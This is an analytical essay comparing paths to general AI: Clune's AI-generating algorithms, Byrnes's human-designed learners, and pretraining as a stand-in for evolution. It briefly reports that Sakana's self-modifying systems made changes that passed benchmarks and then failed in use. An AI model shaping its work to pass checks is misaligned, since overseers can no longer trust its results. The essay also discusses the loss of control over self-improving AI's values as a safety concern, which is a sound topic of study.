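An architecture is the arrangement of a network's parts and connections. Animal brains consist of many different modules, wired together in particular ways that evolution shaped, and Clune thinks it would be daunting to design anything so complex by hand. An outer loop could instead propose many arrangements, train each one, and keep those that learn best. Clune considered this pillar the best understood. Architecture search took a lot of computation in 2019, but so did training deep networks in 2010, and there are ways to reduce the computation, such as software that predicts how well a design will do before anyone trains it.

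One way to find a learning algorithm is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which searches for good starting weights. Another uses a recurrent network, in which activity at one moment feeds back into the next. The outer loop chooses the network's weights and keeps them fixed while the network attempts a new task. Any improvement during the task must then come from changes in the network's activity, so the weights act as a learning algorithm. A recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, so this search could find a better learning algorithm than any people have written. On simple tasks, such networks have learned when to try something new and when to stick with what already works.

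Clune's group also gave the outer loop more kinds of networks to work with. In some, connections strengthen when the neurons at both ends are active together, so the network can store information in its connections as well as in its activity. In others, some neurons can turn learning up or down elsewhere in the network. This helps with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old skills as it acquires new ones. One of the group's systems learned to avoid this problem across a sequence of 600 tasks.

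Clune considered creating environments the hardest and least studied pillar. A learner needs suitable tasks, a reward that defines success in each, and an order that matches what it can already do. Writing such a curriculum by hand would be slow, and people might misjudge what an artificial student needs. In one experiment, Clune's group trained a network to produce artificial images for teaching a second network to read handwritten digits. The second network learned four times faster from these images than from real ones, even though the artificial images looked nothing like digits.

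That experiment had a clear target, since the researchers could test how well the student read real digits. General intelligence has no such convenient score. An IQ test can't guide a search that starts from something like bacteria, because every candidate fails it equally. A score can also reward changes that lead to a dead end. Clune prefers an open-ended search, which invents new environments as its learners master the old ones. POET, an early system he worked on, did this with simple obstacle courses. But he had only tentative ideas about how such a search should judge its environments, and this was the largest gap in the plan.

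### An expensive search for a quick learner

Critics of learning everything from data often say that it needs far too many examples, and that engineers should build in human knowledge instead. Clune accepts that the outer loop would be extremely inefficient, but argues that it is worthwhile because it could produce a learner that, like a person, needs very few examples.

Clune agrees that, in one sense, the whole system is still inefficient, because it has only moved the waste into the process that makes the learner. For many purposes, though, the important measure is how many examples the learner needs once a new problem arrives. When a new disease appears, doctors have only a few cases to study and cannot obtain thousands more. A learner that can manage with those few cases is valuable however much experience went into making it.

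A rough calculation shows when an outer loop is worth running. Suppose it uses a billion examples to produce a learner that needs 10 examples per new problem, where an ordinary learner needs 10,000. If every example takes the same resources to obtain, the search saves more than it uses after about 100,000 problems. If the outer loop's examples come from a simulator and each takes a ten-thousandth of the resources of a real one, that number falls to about ten. Clune calls AI-GAs a bet on learning in simulated worlds. He expects that a general AI produced in simulation could quickly learn how the real world works, much as a person adapts to a new country.

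However, an outer loop selects learners that are quick on the tasks it gives them, and they may be no quicker on other kinds of tasks. Human beings evolved in a rich and changing world, whereas a learner from a narrow simulator might be very good at learning new obstacle courses and useless at learning about diseases. Clune's case for cheap simulated experience therefore depends heavily on how the environments are generated, the part of the plan he knew least about.

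### Not an evolutionary approach

Despite these comparisons, Clune insists that AI-GAs are not an "evolutionary approach", because an evolutionary algorithm is only one possible outer loop. Researchers could instead follow a gradient, as in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning. They could also use reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they have led to reward, or use a statistical model to choose which design to try next. Clune also avoided the label because many machine-learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods, and he didn't want them to dismiss his idea by association.

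This flexibility makes the plan more practical, but it also weakens one of the arguments for it. Clune argues that his is the only route we can be sure is possible, because evolution has already produced intelligence. That certainty applies, at most, to a process with the features that made evolution succeed, and nobody knows exactly which features those were. A gradient-based search through simulated tasks might leave out something essential, or it might work far better than evolution did. The less a program resembles evolution, the less evolution's success assures us that the program will work.

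Researchers would give an AI-GA some building blocks to start from, which might include neural networks, several types of neuron, and separate niches in which populations compete. Clune hypothesizes that people would have to discover fewer building blocks this way than on the manual path, and that those blocks would be easier to combine.

Clune conceded that the manual path uses computation more efficiently and that the computation an AI-GA would need was not yet available. He expected manual methods to produce the better systems in the near to middle term, but thought an AI-GA was more likely to reach general AI first, though he was very unsure of this. He argued that even a 1–5% chance of being first would justify a corresponding share of research investment.

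Clune also allowed that the manual path might need only a few building blocks, but he said that if a few simple principles were enough to learn everything else, the result would look more like an AI-GA than like manual engineering. This makes his prediction hard to test. Language models became powerful through one main architecture, a simple prediction task, a great deal of data and computation, and much further engineering. Their builders did not have to assemble hundreds of separately invented modules, so Clune was right to doubt that route. But people designed the architecture and the training method, so these models are hardly a success for automatic design either.

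### The bitter lesson

Clune supports his expectation with an argument from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews seventy years of AI research and finds a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a simpler method that can use much more computation outperforms their program.

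In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained detailed knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton attributes these results to the falling cost of computation. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more computation becomes available, and search and learning make the best use of it. He concludes that people should build in only the methods a machine needs to discover knowledge for itself.

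Sutton's examples support learning over built-in knowledge, but none of them involves an outer loop that designs a learner. People wrote the chess program's search procedure and chose the learning method for Go. His explanation also doesn't establish how soon automatic design would overtake manual design. If automatic design needs a million times more computation, it may take decades for computation to become cheap enough to make up the difference, and people designing AI by hand could reach general AI first.

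Sutton and Clune differ more clearly in what they are trying to build. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Sutton said his quest was to "design an AI agent's mind" that contains nothing specific to the world and learns from experience (The Tech, 2026). He calls his proposed design Oak. According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk he gave on it, an Oak agent continually creates its own features, sets itself subtasks based on them, learns to carry these out, and plans with what it has learned. It also adjusts a separate step size for each weight, which determines how far that weight moves in response to an error. This is meta-learning, but on a small scale and within a plan that Sutton and his colleagues worked out themselves.

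| | Manual path | Sutton's Oak | AI-GA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the world | Training, often with some help from people | The agent's own experience | Training |
| Architecture | People | People, though the agent creates its own features | Outer loop |
| Learning algorithm | People | People, apart from the step sizes | Outer loop |
| Training environments | People | Whatever the agent encounters | Outer loop |
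| Basic materials, such as types of neuron | People | People | People |

Some writers now apply the lesson to AI research as a whole. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, a commentary that discusses a study by an MIT team, predicts that AI systems will eventually modify the weights of neural networks directly, with no person involved. This goes well beyond Sutton's evidence. In his examples, people replaced their own ideas about chess or speech with a general method. Finding that method is a different problem, and the past success of search and learning does not guarantee that they will solve it efficiently.

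### Starting from a language model

In 2019, Clune described an algorithm that would improve itself "from scratch", though he suggested that access to the internet might speed up the creation of environments. Language models have since given the search a much better starting point, because they already contain much of what people have written and can read and write code.

A language model can make the outer loop's variation informed, because it can read a design, suggest why it performed badly and propose a fix. This brings it close to the intelligent experimenter that Turing's scheme depended on. The designs can also be programs built around an existing model, so the search doesn't have to rediscover language or basic reasoning first.

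Language models may also help with a problem that troubled Clune, which was how to keep an open-ended search focused on subjects that matter to people. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. They argue that any superhuman AI would need this property and that the ingredients for it now exist. They propose building on foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data, to make discoveries that are relevant to people. Clune took up the same theme in a March 2025 talk, advertised by the University of Toronto (2025), on open-ended and AI-generating algorithms "in the era of foundation models".

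The change makes Clune's plan need much less computation, but it also makes evolution a less direct precedent. Natural selection happened without human knowledge to draw on or anything that could read genomes and suggest changes. People also designed the architectures and training methods of language models by hand, so the present plan mixes the two paths. Clune anticipated something like this in 2019, when he wrote that a general AI from either path could speed up progress on the other.

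Advocates have changed the precedent they cite accordingly. Recursive, a company that Clune co-founded, credits human intelligence to "Darwinian and cultural evolution", both of which accumulate varied discoveries and build new ones from them. Cultural evolution is a closer match for a search in which language models propose the ideas, but it doesn't show that a mindless search can produce intelligence, which was the original appeal of the argument from evolution. The people who developed science were already intelligent when they began, so their success shows only what intelligent researchers can do with accumulated knowledge.

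The name of the goal has also changed. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, uses "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" interchangeably, but the two can differ. The simplest AI-GA improves its learners with a fixed search procedure, whereas in a self-improving system the AI also does the searching, so a better AI should improve the search. Natural selection has only a weak counterpart to this, in genes that affect how useful later mutations are likely to be. If the feedback is strong, evolution's slowness is little guide to how fast such a system could progress.

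### Companies and money

For some years, Clune's idea had only modest backing. He wrote his 2019 paper at the University of Wyoming and Uber's AI laboratory, then moved to OpenAI in early 2020. Most of his Uber team followed within months. He told Heaven that OpenAI liked the idea and wanted him to pursue it there.

By 2026, investors were funding it on a much larger scale. Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence, emerged from stealth in May with $650 million in funding and a valuation of $4.65 billion. It had fewer than thirty staff, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). Its chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, and another founder, Tim Rocktäschel, co-wrote the paper by Hughes and colleagues. In a statement titled *Recursive Superintelligence*, GV, one of the lead investors, describes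 a planned system that would identify its own limitations, write its own tests and rewrite its own code. The company intends to start with AI research and then move to other sciences.

Socher sums up the plan as "AI is code, and AI can code". This leaves out an expensive step. Most of what a language model has learned is in its weights, and testing a change to its training code can require a new training run. In July 2026, Recursive signed a $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's computers (Amazon, 2026), equal to nearly two-thirds of the money it had raised two months earlier. The computing power that Clune lacked in 2019 is now available, but it still takes up much of the budget. Amazon also reported that the system had set new records on three benchmarks, in one case beating a record that people had built up over two years.

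Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, wants the outer loop to be efficient too, which departs from the trade-off Clune accepts. Its *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, which announces a laboratory for self-improving AI, says that the company aims to build the most sample-efficient self-improvement engine, not the one that uses the most computation. One of Sakana's programs, in which language models propose changes to code, solved difficult optimization problems in only 150 trials. The company points out that human intelligence evolved under strict constraints. That is true of individual brains, which run on very little energy, but the search that produced them had billions of years and an immense number of organisms. Evolution is therefore a poor precedent for an efficient search, although it is a good one for an efficient brain. Sakana's own results with language models support its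 approach better, but the company also acknowledges that its systems have made changes to themselves that passed benchmarks and then failed in use.

Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Sutton and Javed, his former student, as the founders of Oak Lab. Sutton objects to the starting point that Recursive and Sakana share. According to The Decoder, he thinks language models receive their knowledge when people build them, instead of discovering it through continual learning. In his view, anyone who begins the search with such a model has already ignored the bitter lesson. Clune can reply that the model is only a tool for finding a better learner, and that the final design need not resemble it.

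Clune still worries about where this leads. In 2019 he thought the AI-GA route was more dangerous than the manual one, because it might succeed suddenly and its designers would have less control over the AI's values. He now gives three reasons for working on it anyway: he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks, he thinks someone will build self-improving AI whatever he does, and he believes open-ended methods can help find and fix dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Only the last is a reason to prefer his method, since the other two would apply to almost any fast route to powerful AI.

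Clune is also fairly cautious about timing. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* that Clune puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Clune compares it to image generation about a decade ago, when the pictures were still poor. Zitong Yang, whose doctoral dissertation at Stanford University was on the subject, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. If a system cannot judge whether a change has helped, it may stall after the first round. This is a serious objection to an outer loop, because selection only works if better designs get better scores.

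The largest AI companies have begun to automate their own research without starting from Clune's plan. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Anthropic uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. People still give the instruction, so Yang's point about who chooses the goals also applies here.

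## The case that people design the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects people to write the learning algorithm and use automated search to adjust only a few settings, whereas Clune would leave the algorithm's invention to an outer loop. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) accepts that evolution and AI training look alike, since each has an outer process that improves an inner one. But he denies that such a process will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way evolution produced the human brain.

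### Two conditions for the analogy

When a program learns to play Pac-Man, the outer algorithm is usually gradient descent. The inner algorithm is the trained network, which chooses moves based on the screen. In nature, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is the brain. Byrnes's "outer algorithm" therefore includes the ordinary training of a single network, not only an outer loop that tests whole designs.

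Byrnes sets two conditions for extending this parallel to general AI. One is that the outer algorithm must be the lead designer, meaning it works out what the inner algorithm is and how it learns. People would then wonder how the resulting algorithm learns. It might, for example, plan by searching through possible futures without its makers knowing. A search that only chooses the number of layers in a network doesn't meet this condition, because people wrote the algorithm whose settings it adjusts.

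For the comparison with evolution to hold, the inner algorithm also has to be the general intelligence by itself. Human thought depends on continued learning but not on continued evolution. The brain's innate learning algorithm constantly changes what a person knows, even during a conversation, and without it the person would be like an amnesiac. Byrnes thinks general AI will probably work the same way, in which case its learning algorithm would be part of the intelligence and evolution would be the wrong comparison for that algorithm.

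Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to source code and a lifetime of learning to the training run, with engineers taking the place of evolution. Biological estimates of the computation that AI needs would then be based on one human lifetime instead of the history of life. Byrnes guesses that developers would need 10 to 100 full training runs to find good settings, so the total would be only 10 to 100 times the computation of a single lifetime.

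### Slow trials and readable code

Byrnes argues that automated search is a poor fit for learning algorithms, even though gradient descent already produces image recognizers that nobody could write by hand. He thinks search suits algorithms that are very complicated and take little compute to run. An image recognizer can run thousands of times a second, and it has to capture a huge number of details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A single run of a learning algorithm, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the algorithm rests on a few general principles, such as that things seen before are likely to turn up again.

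Byrnes argues that the principles can be simple even though evolution took billions of years to produce a technological civilization, because a good learning algorithm also needs suitable rewards, a large enough brain and the right environment. Early humans gained nothing from sharing ideas if nobody was listening, or from listening if nobody had ideas to share. AI developers can start with a culture already full of ideas.

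The slowness of learning is central to the argument. If an outer loop has to find a learner that starts with no knowledge and builds a common-sense understanding of the world, it can test how good a design is only after the learner has had time to learn. A human brain takes years to build such an understanding, and Byrnes thinks that an early, barely working AI version would need at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. Within the life of a technology project, the search might therefore collect dozens of bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is enough to choose good values for some settings, but not to produce an algorithm that the programmers would never have thought of. By contrast, the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, could draw on many gigabytes of information.

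Byrnes also believes that programmers would step in before the search finished. They would study each run, think of reasons why it went badly, and test fixes on a small scale. They might also save time by carrying an AI's knowledge over from one version to the next. But then people would have to design how the AI stores that knowledge, and that design would determine much of how the AI works.

This argument is weaker if the search doesn't need full-length trials. An outer loop can run many trials at once, as evolution did, and it can test designs on small networks and short tasks. But small tests help only if their results predict how a design will perform at full size, and a short task may be a poor test of whether a learner can keep building on its own discoveries for years.

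Byrnes also appeals to the history of engineering. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they did not build thousands of random aircraft and keep the ones that flew best. Similarly, people invented all the well-known learning algorithms. One commenter replied that machine learning differs from aviation because it already relies on huge automated searches, and its trained networks have improved greatly while the outer algorithms have changed little. Byrnes conceded that historical comparisons have limits, but said the outer algorithms had changed too, most notably with the transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

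Code that people understand should also run faster. A large neural network can in principle imitate any algorithm, but most of its computation is matrix multiplication. If the inner algorithm needs a memory, the search has to build one out of these multiplications, whereas a programmer would use the memory on the chip. Byrnes thinks this could make an algorithm found by search slower by orders of magnitude. A commenter expected much less than a tenfold slowdown, because developers can choose a network that suits the best available hardware and use training to find out how to use it.

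### Evolved learning rules

Another commenter accused Byrnes of attacking a straw man and ignoring both Clune and the bitter lesson. The commenter cited AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning programs from basic mathematical operations, and population-based training, in which many agents train side by side and the better ones replace the worse. The commenter also cited a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues, whose evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference (TD) learning, a well-known method that corrects each prediction of future reward by comparing it with the one made a moment later.

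Byrnes answered that the Co-Reyes search supplied only one piece of its best algorithm, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce. To run the algorithm, he would first have to write what he guessed were thousands of lines of ordinary reinforcement-learning code, which determine how the agent chooses actions, stores its experience and updates itself. By his count, the formula contains at most 104 bits, so the search chose from at most 2^104 possibilities (about 2 × 10^31), a tiny fraction of all algorithms. These included TD learning because the researchers had deliberately made their search able to express existing methods. They could also read the winning formula and explain why it made sense.

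This is a good answer to the claim that the search invented TD learning unaided. It is weaker against AutoML-Zero, where people supplied much less of the algorithm, and it can't show that a larger search would fail. Byrnes himself wrote that general AI might be just a few more outer-loop searches away, though he doubted it. He objected to the idea that a search would do most of the design and leave its makers baffled by the result.

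Byrnes reads the bitter lesson as advice against programming in facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess, not against writing learning algorithms.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as human design. One commenter expected training to shape the large-scale structure of a network, much as evolution shaped the brain, by giving some parts to vision and others to language, and eventually to shape how the network changes its own weights. Byrnes replied that a description of how the brain's regions connect might take hundreds or a few thousand bits, and that people could get this information from neuroscience papers, trial and error or an automated search. He would still call the result a human design if people understood the main reason it learned, even if nobody could say why one region learned slightly faster than another. He suspected that they mostly disagreed about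 words.

Language models are a harder case for Byrnes's argument. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could read a new article and answer questions about it, and two commenters argued that gradient descent had therefore already produced a learning algorithm that nobody designed. Byrnes allows that the evolution analogy might work if training produced a model that held a great deal of knowledge and could keep learning without limit on its own. He calls this probably the weakest link in his reasoning. He doubts that it will happen, partly because training puts little pressure on a model to learn how to find answers it has already stored. Developers would also have to solve open-ended learning twice, once in the training method and again inside the network.

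### Does evolution's computation matter?

Byrnes's argument is about how people will build general AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, separately objects to using evolution to forecast when they will build it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines arguing with a series of forecasters, one of whom estimates that all the brains that existed before modern humans performed a total of about 10^43 operations.

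Yudkowsky responds that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He argues that evolution and engineers also use computation in very different ways, and that comparing their computation looks reasonable only because we know so little about the details.

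According to Yudkowsky, when general AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about making minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, but they can predict the direction of the error in an estimate based on evolution. People seldom lose knowledge, so the computing power they need to make a mind keeps falling. Rerunning evolution is the method for people who have no idea how to design a mind, so a forecast that assumes it will overestimate the computing power required.

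The last forecaster in the dialogue represents Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report there. Cotra based her forecast mainly on estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network comparable to the brain, and her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Her report also included an evolution anchor, an estimate that all nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41 FLOP (arithmetic operations).

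Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that these figures were useful as loose upper bounds. He argued that engineers can probably use computation at least as efficiently as evolution did, so they should need no more of it. By the time anyone can afford that much, somebody will probably have succeeded by that method or a cheaper one. Karnofsky thought it was reasonable to reject 10^43 as a central estimate, but he did not see how it could be irrelevant.

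Yudkowsky's argument partly supports Karnofsky here, since a figure that is predictably too high is still informative. But it is an upper bound only if that much computation would be enough. A count of operations in nervous systems leaves out the animals' environment, which a simulation would also have to supply. And if human intelligence required extraordinary luck, a single rerun of evolution would almost certainly fail. Cotra had also treated her overall results as a rough central estimate, because she thought other obstacles might offset the discovery of methods that need less computation. Yudkowsky therefore had some reason to attack her results as predictions.

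Yudkowsky also doubted that the training method in Cotra's report could produce human-level intelligence. He suspected that a much larger GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Language models have since gone much further, although they also use training methods that GPT-3 lacked. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges that Cotra's assumptions mostly held up better than those of her challengers, but that her date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Most dates now under discussion fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Her forecast was probably too late, as Yudkowsky expected, but an upper bound should also be too late rather than too early.

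### When AI systems write the code

In 2021, Byrnes could treat the choice as between human engineers and fairly simple search programs, but language models are now another kind of designer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that much of science consists of choosing a direction, running experiments and checking the results. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he finds that AI tools already speed up human scientists and automate parts of this work.

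An experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, shows how hard it is to classify the new designer. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy had an AI agent try to improve 630 lines of code that trained a small language model. In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made training a larger model 11% faster.

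Some critics said Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of AutoML, an older set of methods that tune AI systems automatically, often with random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy replied that older searches for network architectures were "totally useless by comparison". His agent was a language model that could write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and use the internet.

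Both sides are partly right. The agent kept changes that improved a score, and about 97% of its experiments produced nothing worth keeping, much like selection. But it could also read research papers and form hypotheses about what to try, as an engineer does. Its ability to use existing research undermines Byrnes's argument from slow trials. A search that begins with no knowledge has to get all the information for a new design from its own results, whereas an AI that has read the literature starts with most of that information and can save its few full-scale trials for questions the literature leaves open.

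Karpathy's agent was still far from being the lead designer, since people wrote the learner and the agent made 20 improvements to it. But the method doesn't limit the agent to small changes. Karpathy expects the leading AI companies to use swarms of agents that tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger models, with people contributing "optionally".

If such a swarm wrote a new learning algorithm that people could read and understand, Byrnes would be right that general AI comes from deliberate design, but wrong about who does the designing. If the swarm instead accumulated thousands of changes because each one raised a score, and neither people nor the agents could explain why the whole system learned, the process would be much closer to evolution, however cleverly the agents had chosen each change. One way to tell the two apart is to ask the agents to predict the results of their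 experiments, since good engineers can often do this and blind mutation involves no prediction.

Byrnes himself does not expect language models to become designers of this kind. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) puts them in the same category as Google and PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. They help researchers, but he doesn't think they will do research on their own as people do. He believes that general AI won't arrive until somebody works out a fairly simple learning algorithm that the human cortex already uses. After that, he guesses that training an AI to human level will take about one consumer graphics chip. He also thinks that 30 person-years of work or less could turn the first impressive version into a superintelligence.

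The comparison with PyTorch looks strained now that language models propose experiments and prove theorems. In early 2026, Byrnes acknowledged that coding agents were important and more powerful than he would have guessed. But he attributed much of their skill to the vast amount of existing code and the billions of dollars companies spend on specialized training data. He doubted that millions of language models, sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore, would build whole new fields of knowledge as humanity did. One reader suggested that each generation of models could train the next on what it had learned, but Byrnes expected the models to learn their mistakes along with their discoveries and get worse over time.

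However, the sealed box is a very demanding test. An AI researcher in a real laboratory can run experiments, read new papers and ask people for help, so it could invent a better learning algorithm without being able to rebuild civilization from nothing. Byrnes also replies that he isn't sure it would matter if language models did find the new algorithm, because his main concern is what happens afterwards. With this reply, he keeps his warning about the new kind of AI but gives up the claim that people will design it.

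## Pretraining as a stand-in for evolution, and the question of sample efficiency

Byrnes compares an AI's training run with a human lifetime, and by that comparison language models are very inefficient learners. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still a decade away*, his October 2025 interview with Karpathy. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is more than 200,000 times as many words as a child hears by age five. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, and the companies with the strongest models seldom publish a figure.

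Some researchers think this comparison is unfair to the models, because evolution shaped the child's brain before the child heard a word. In their view, pretraining does for a model what evolution did for the newborn brain, so what a child learns should be compared with what a model learns after pretraining, when it is given a new task.

### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". His example is a baby zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. A reinforcement-learning program usually begins with random actions, but a zebra that began by twitching its muscles at random would not learn to run that quickly, so its brain must start with a great deal already in place. A network with billions of random weights also needs a better starting point. Rerunning evolution to find one is impractical,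 but the internet holds enough text for pretraining to provide one, and reinforcement learning can then improve the model.

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that the genome encodes most animal behaviour by giving newborns highly structured brain connections, which also let them learn very quickly. Many researchers had instead supposed that animals must have clever ways of learning without labels, because young animals don't need the enormous numbers of labelled examples that artificial networks did. As examples of innate behaviour, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, point to spiders that build webs and monkeys that fear snakes soon after birth.

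These examples show that an animal's training isn't limited to its own lifetime. They are less helpful for understanding reading, mathematics or programming, which no animal can do at birth and people learn mostly from others. A newborn human can do far less than a newborn zebra. Karpathy suggests that much of what looks like learning in animals is really maturation, the brain developing more or less on schedule. Maturation may explain why children start walking at about the same age, but it cannot explain how they learn algebra.

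### Sutton's objections

In a September 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton did not accept that pretraining is a good place to start. For Sutton, a prior is an initial belief about what is true, and a learner needs some way to find out whether it was right. A reinforcement learning agent can check because good actions bring reward. A language model instead learns what a person would write next. In Sutton's view, it has no goal, and it can't find out from an ordinary conversation whether it has written the right thing.

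Patel replied that training after pretraining can supply the goal. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, and models that practised on such problems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, closer to planning than to learning about the physical world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience.

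Sutton's point is a good argument against stopping at pretraining but a weaker one against starting there, since a belief acquired without feedback can still be tested later. A model pretrained on text that says glass breaks when it falls can test this once it controls a robot, and it will probably drop fewer glasses than a model without pretraining.

Sutton also says that animals don't learn as language models do. Pretraining is a form of supervised learning, which gives the learner the correct output for each input. Sutton thinks this never happens in nature, and gives the example that squirrels don't go to school. Karpathy mostly agrees. He says that animals watch one another, but nobody operates their muscles for them, and the nearest human case he can think of is an adult guiding a child's hand to use a spoon. He concludes that pretraining reaches a useful starting point by a different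 route and produces a different kind of intelligence. He calls language models ghosts, and suggests that they may be to animals what planes are to birds.

Sutton expects the bitter lesson to apply to language models too, because researchers who begin with human knowledge tend to get locked into it. Karpathy cites AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and beat AlphaGo, which had started from them. But he considers Go a simple, closed world, "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe", and doubts that the same method would work in the messier real world. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are finite but were not a dead end for civilization. He expects language models to reach general AI first and then build successors closer to what Sutton wants. If so, Sutton could be right about the best systems in the long run, even if pretraining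 is the quickest way to reach them.

### What evolved knowledge can explain

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, takes a position between these two. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), that pretraining is meant to stand in for both evolution and childhood but differs from each. A fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, yet seems to know it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

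Sutskever thinks evolution explains much of human sample efficiency in vision, hearing and movement. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with excellent eyesight. He is fairly sure that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. Our ancestors have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution had plenty of time to build in what they needed.

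Mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, yet people learn them reliably and from few examples. Sutskever concludes that people must have a better general method of learning than AI models do, and he believes engineers can find one too. He says one possible obstacle is that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

This argument distinguishes two products of evolution, knowledge and the ability to learn. If Sutskever is right, evolution mainly provided humans with a way to learn these subjects, and a model's enormous stock of facts is a poor substitute for it. One weakness in the argument is that people invented mathematics and programming languages to suit human minds. A notation that nobody could learn from a few examples would not have lasted. Language is an even harder case, since linguists have argued for decades about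 whether children are born with rules specific to grammar.

Sutskever also suggests that the emotions evolution gave people may serve as a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A learner driver feels at once that a turn went badly, whereas the simplest form of reinforcement learning gives a model feedback only after the whole attempt. As evidence, Sutskever recalls reading about a man whose brain damage left him without emotions. The man was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. One patient is weak evidence, but a built-in value function could plausibly explain why people need fewer examples. Sutskever thinks a model might also get a value function from pretraining, but he isn't sure.

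### Training on as many words as a child hears

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition begun in 2023, tests how well a model can learn from a human amount of language. Entrants train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organizers now also limit training to about ten passes through the text, because no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times.

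The most common test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, and the model is correct if it gives that one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Individual people score close to 90%, and their combined judgements reach 96%. The best scores Bazin and colleagues found were 81% for a model trained on 10 million words and 86%, only five percentage points higher, for one trained on 100 million.

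The models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists cite as evidence for innate grammar. A model built like OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 65% on a test of these constructions after training on 10 million words. Such models barely beat guessing on questions formed from statements, even after 50 million words. The kind of training text also matters surprisingly little. Models trained on 4.3 million words of transcribed conversations with children did no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models are different kinds of learner, since a good model of a child should be affected by the kind of language it learns from.

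Entries to the challenge have not been closing the gap quickly. In 2025, the best overall scores in the 100-million-word track came from versions of the 2024 winner that the organizers had retrained for comparison. The fourth round, in 2026, added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) quotes a 6 May snapshot of its leaderboard, in which the best English BLiMP score was 80.75% at about 100 million words. That is below the earlier record, though the round still had months to run.

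Some of the 2025 entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, so most of the trillions of words in a large training run must be contributing something other than basic grammar. Part of that is knowledge, since the small models scored only slightly better than guessing on a test of everyday facts about the world.

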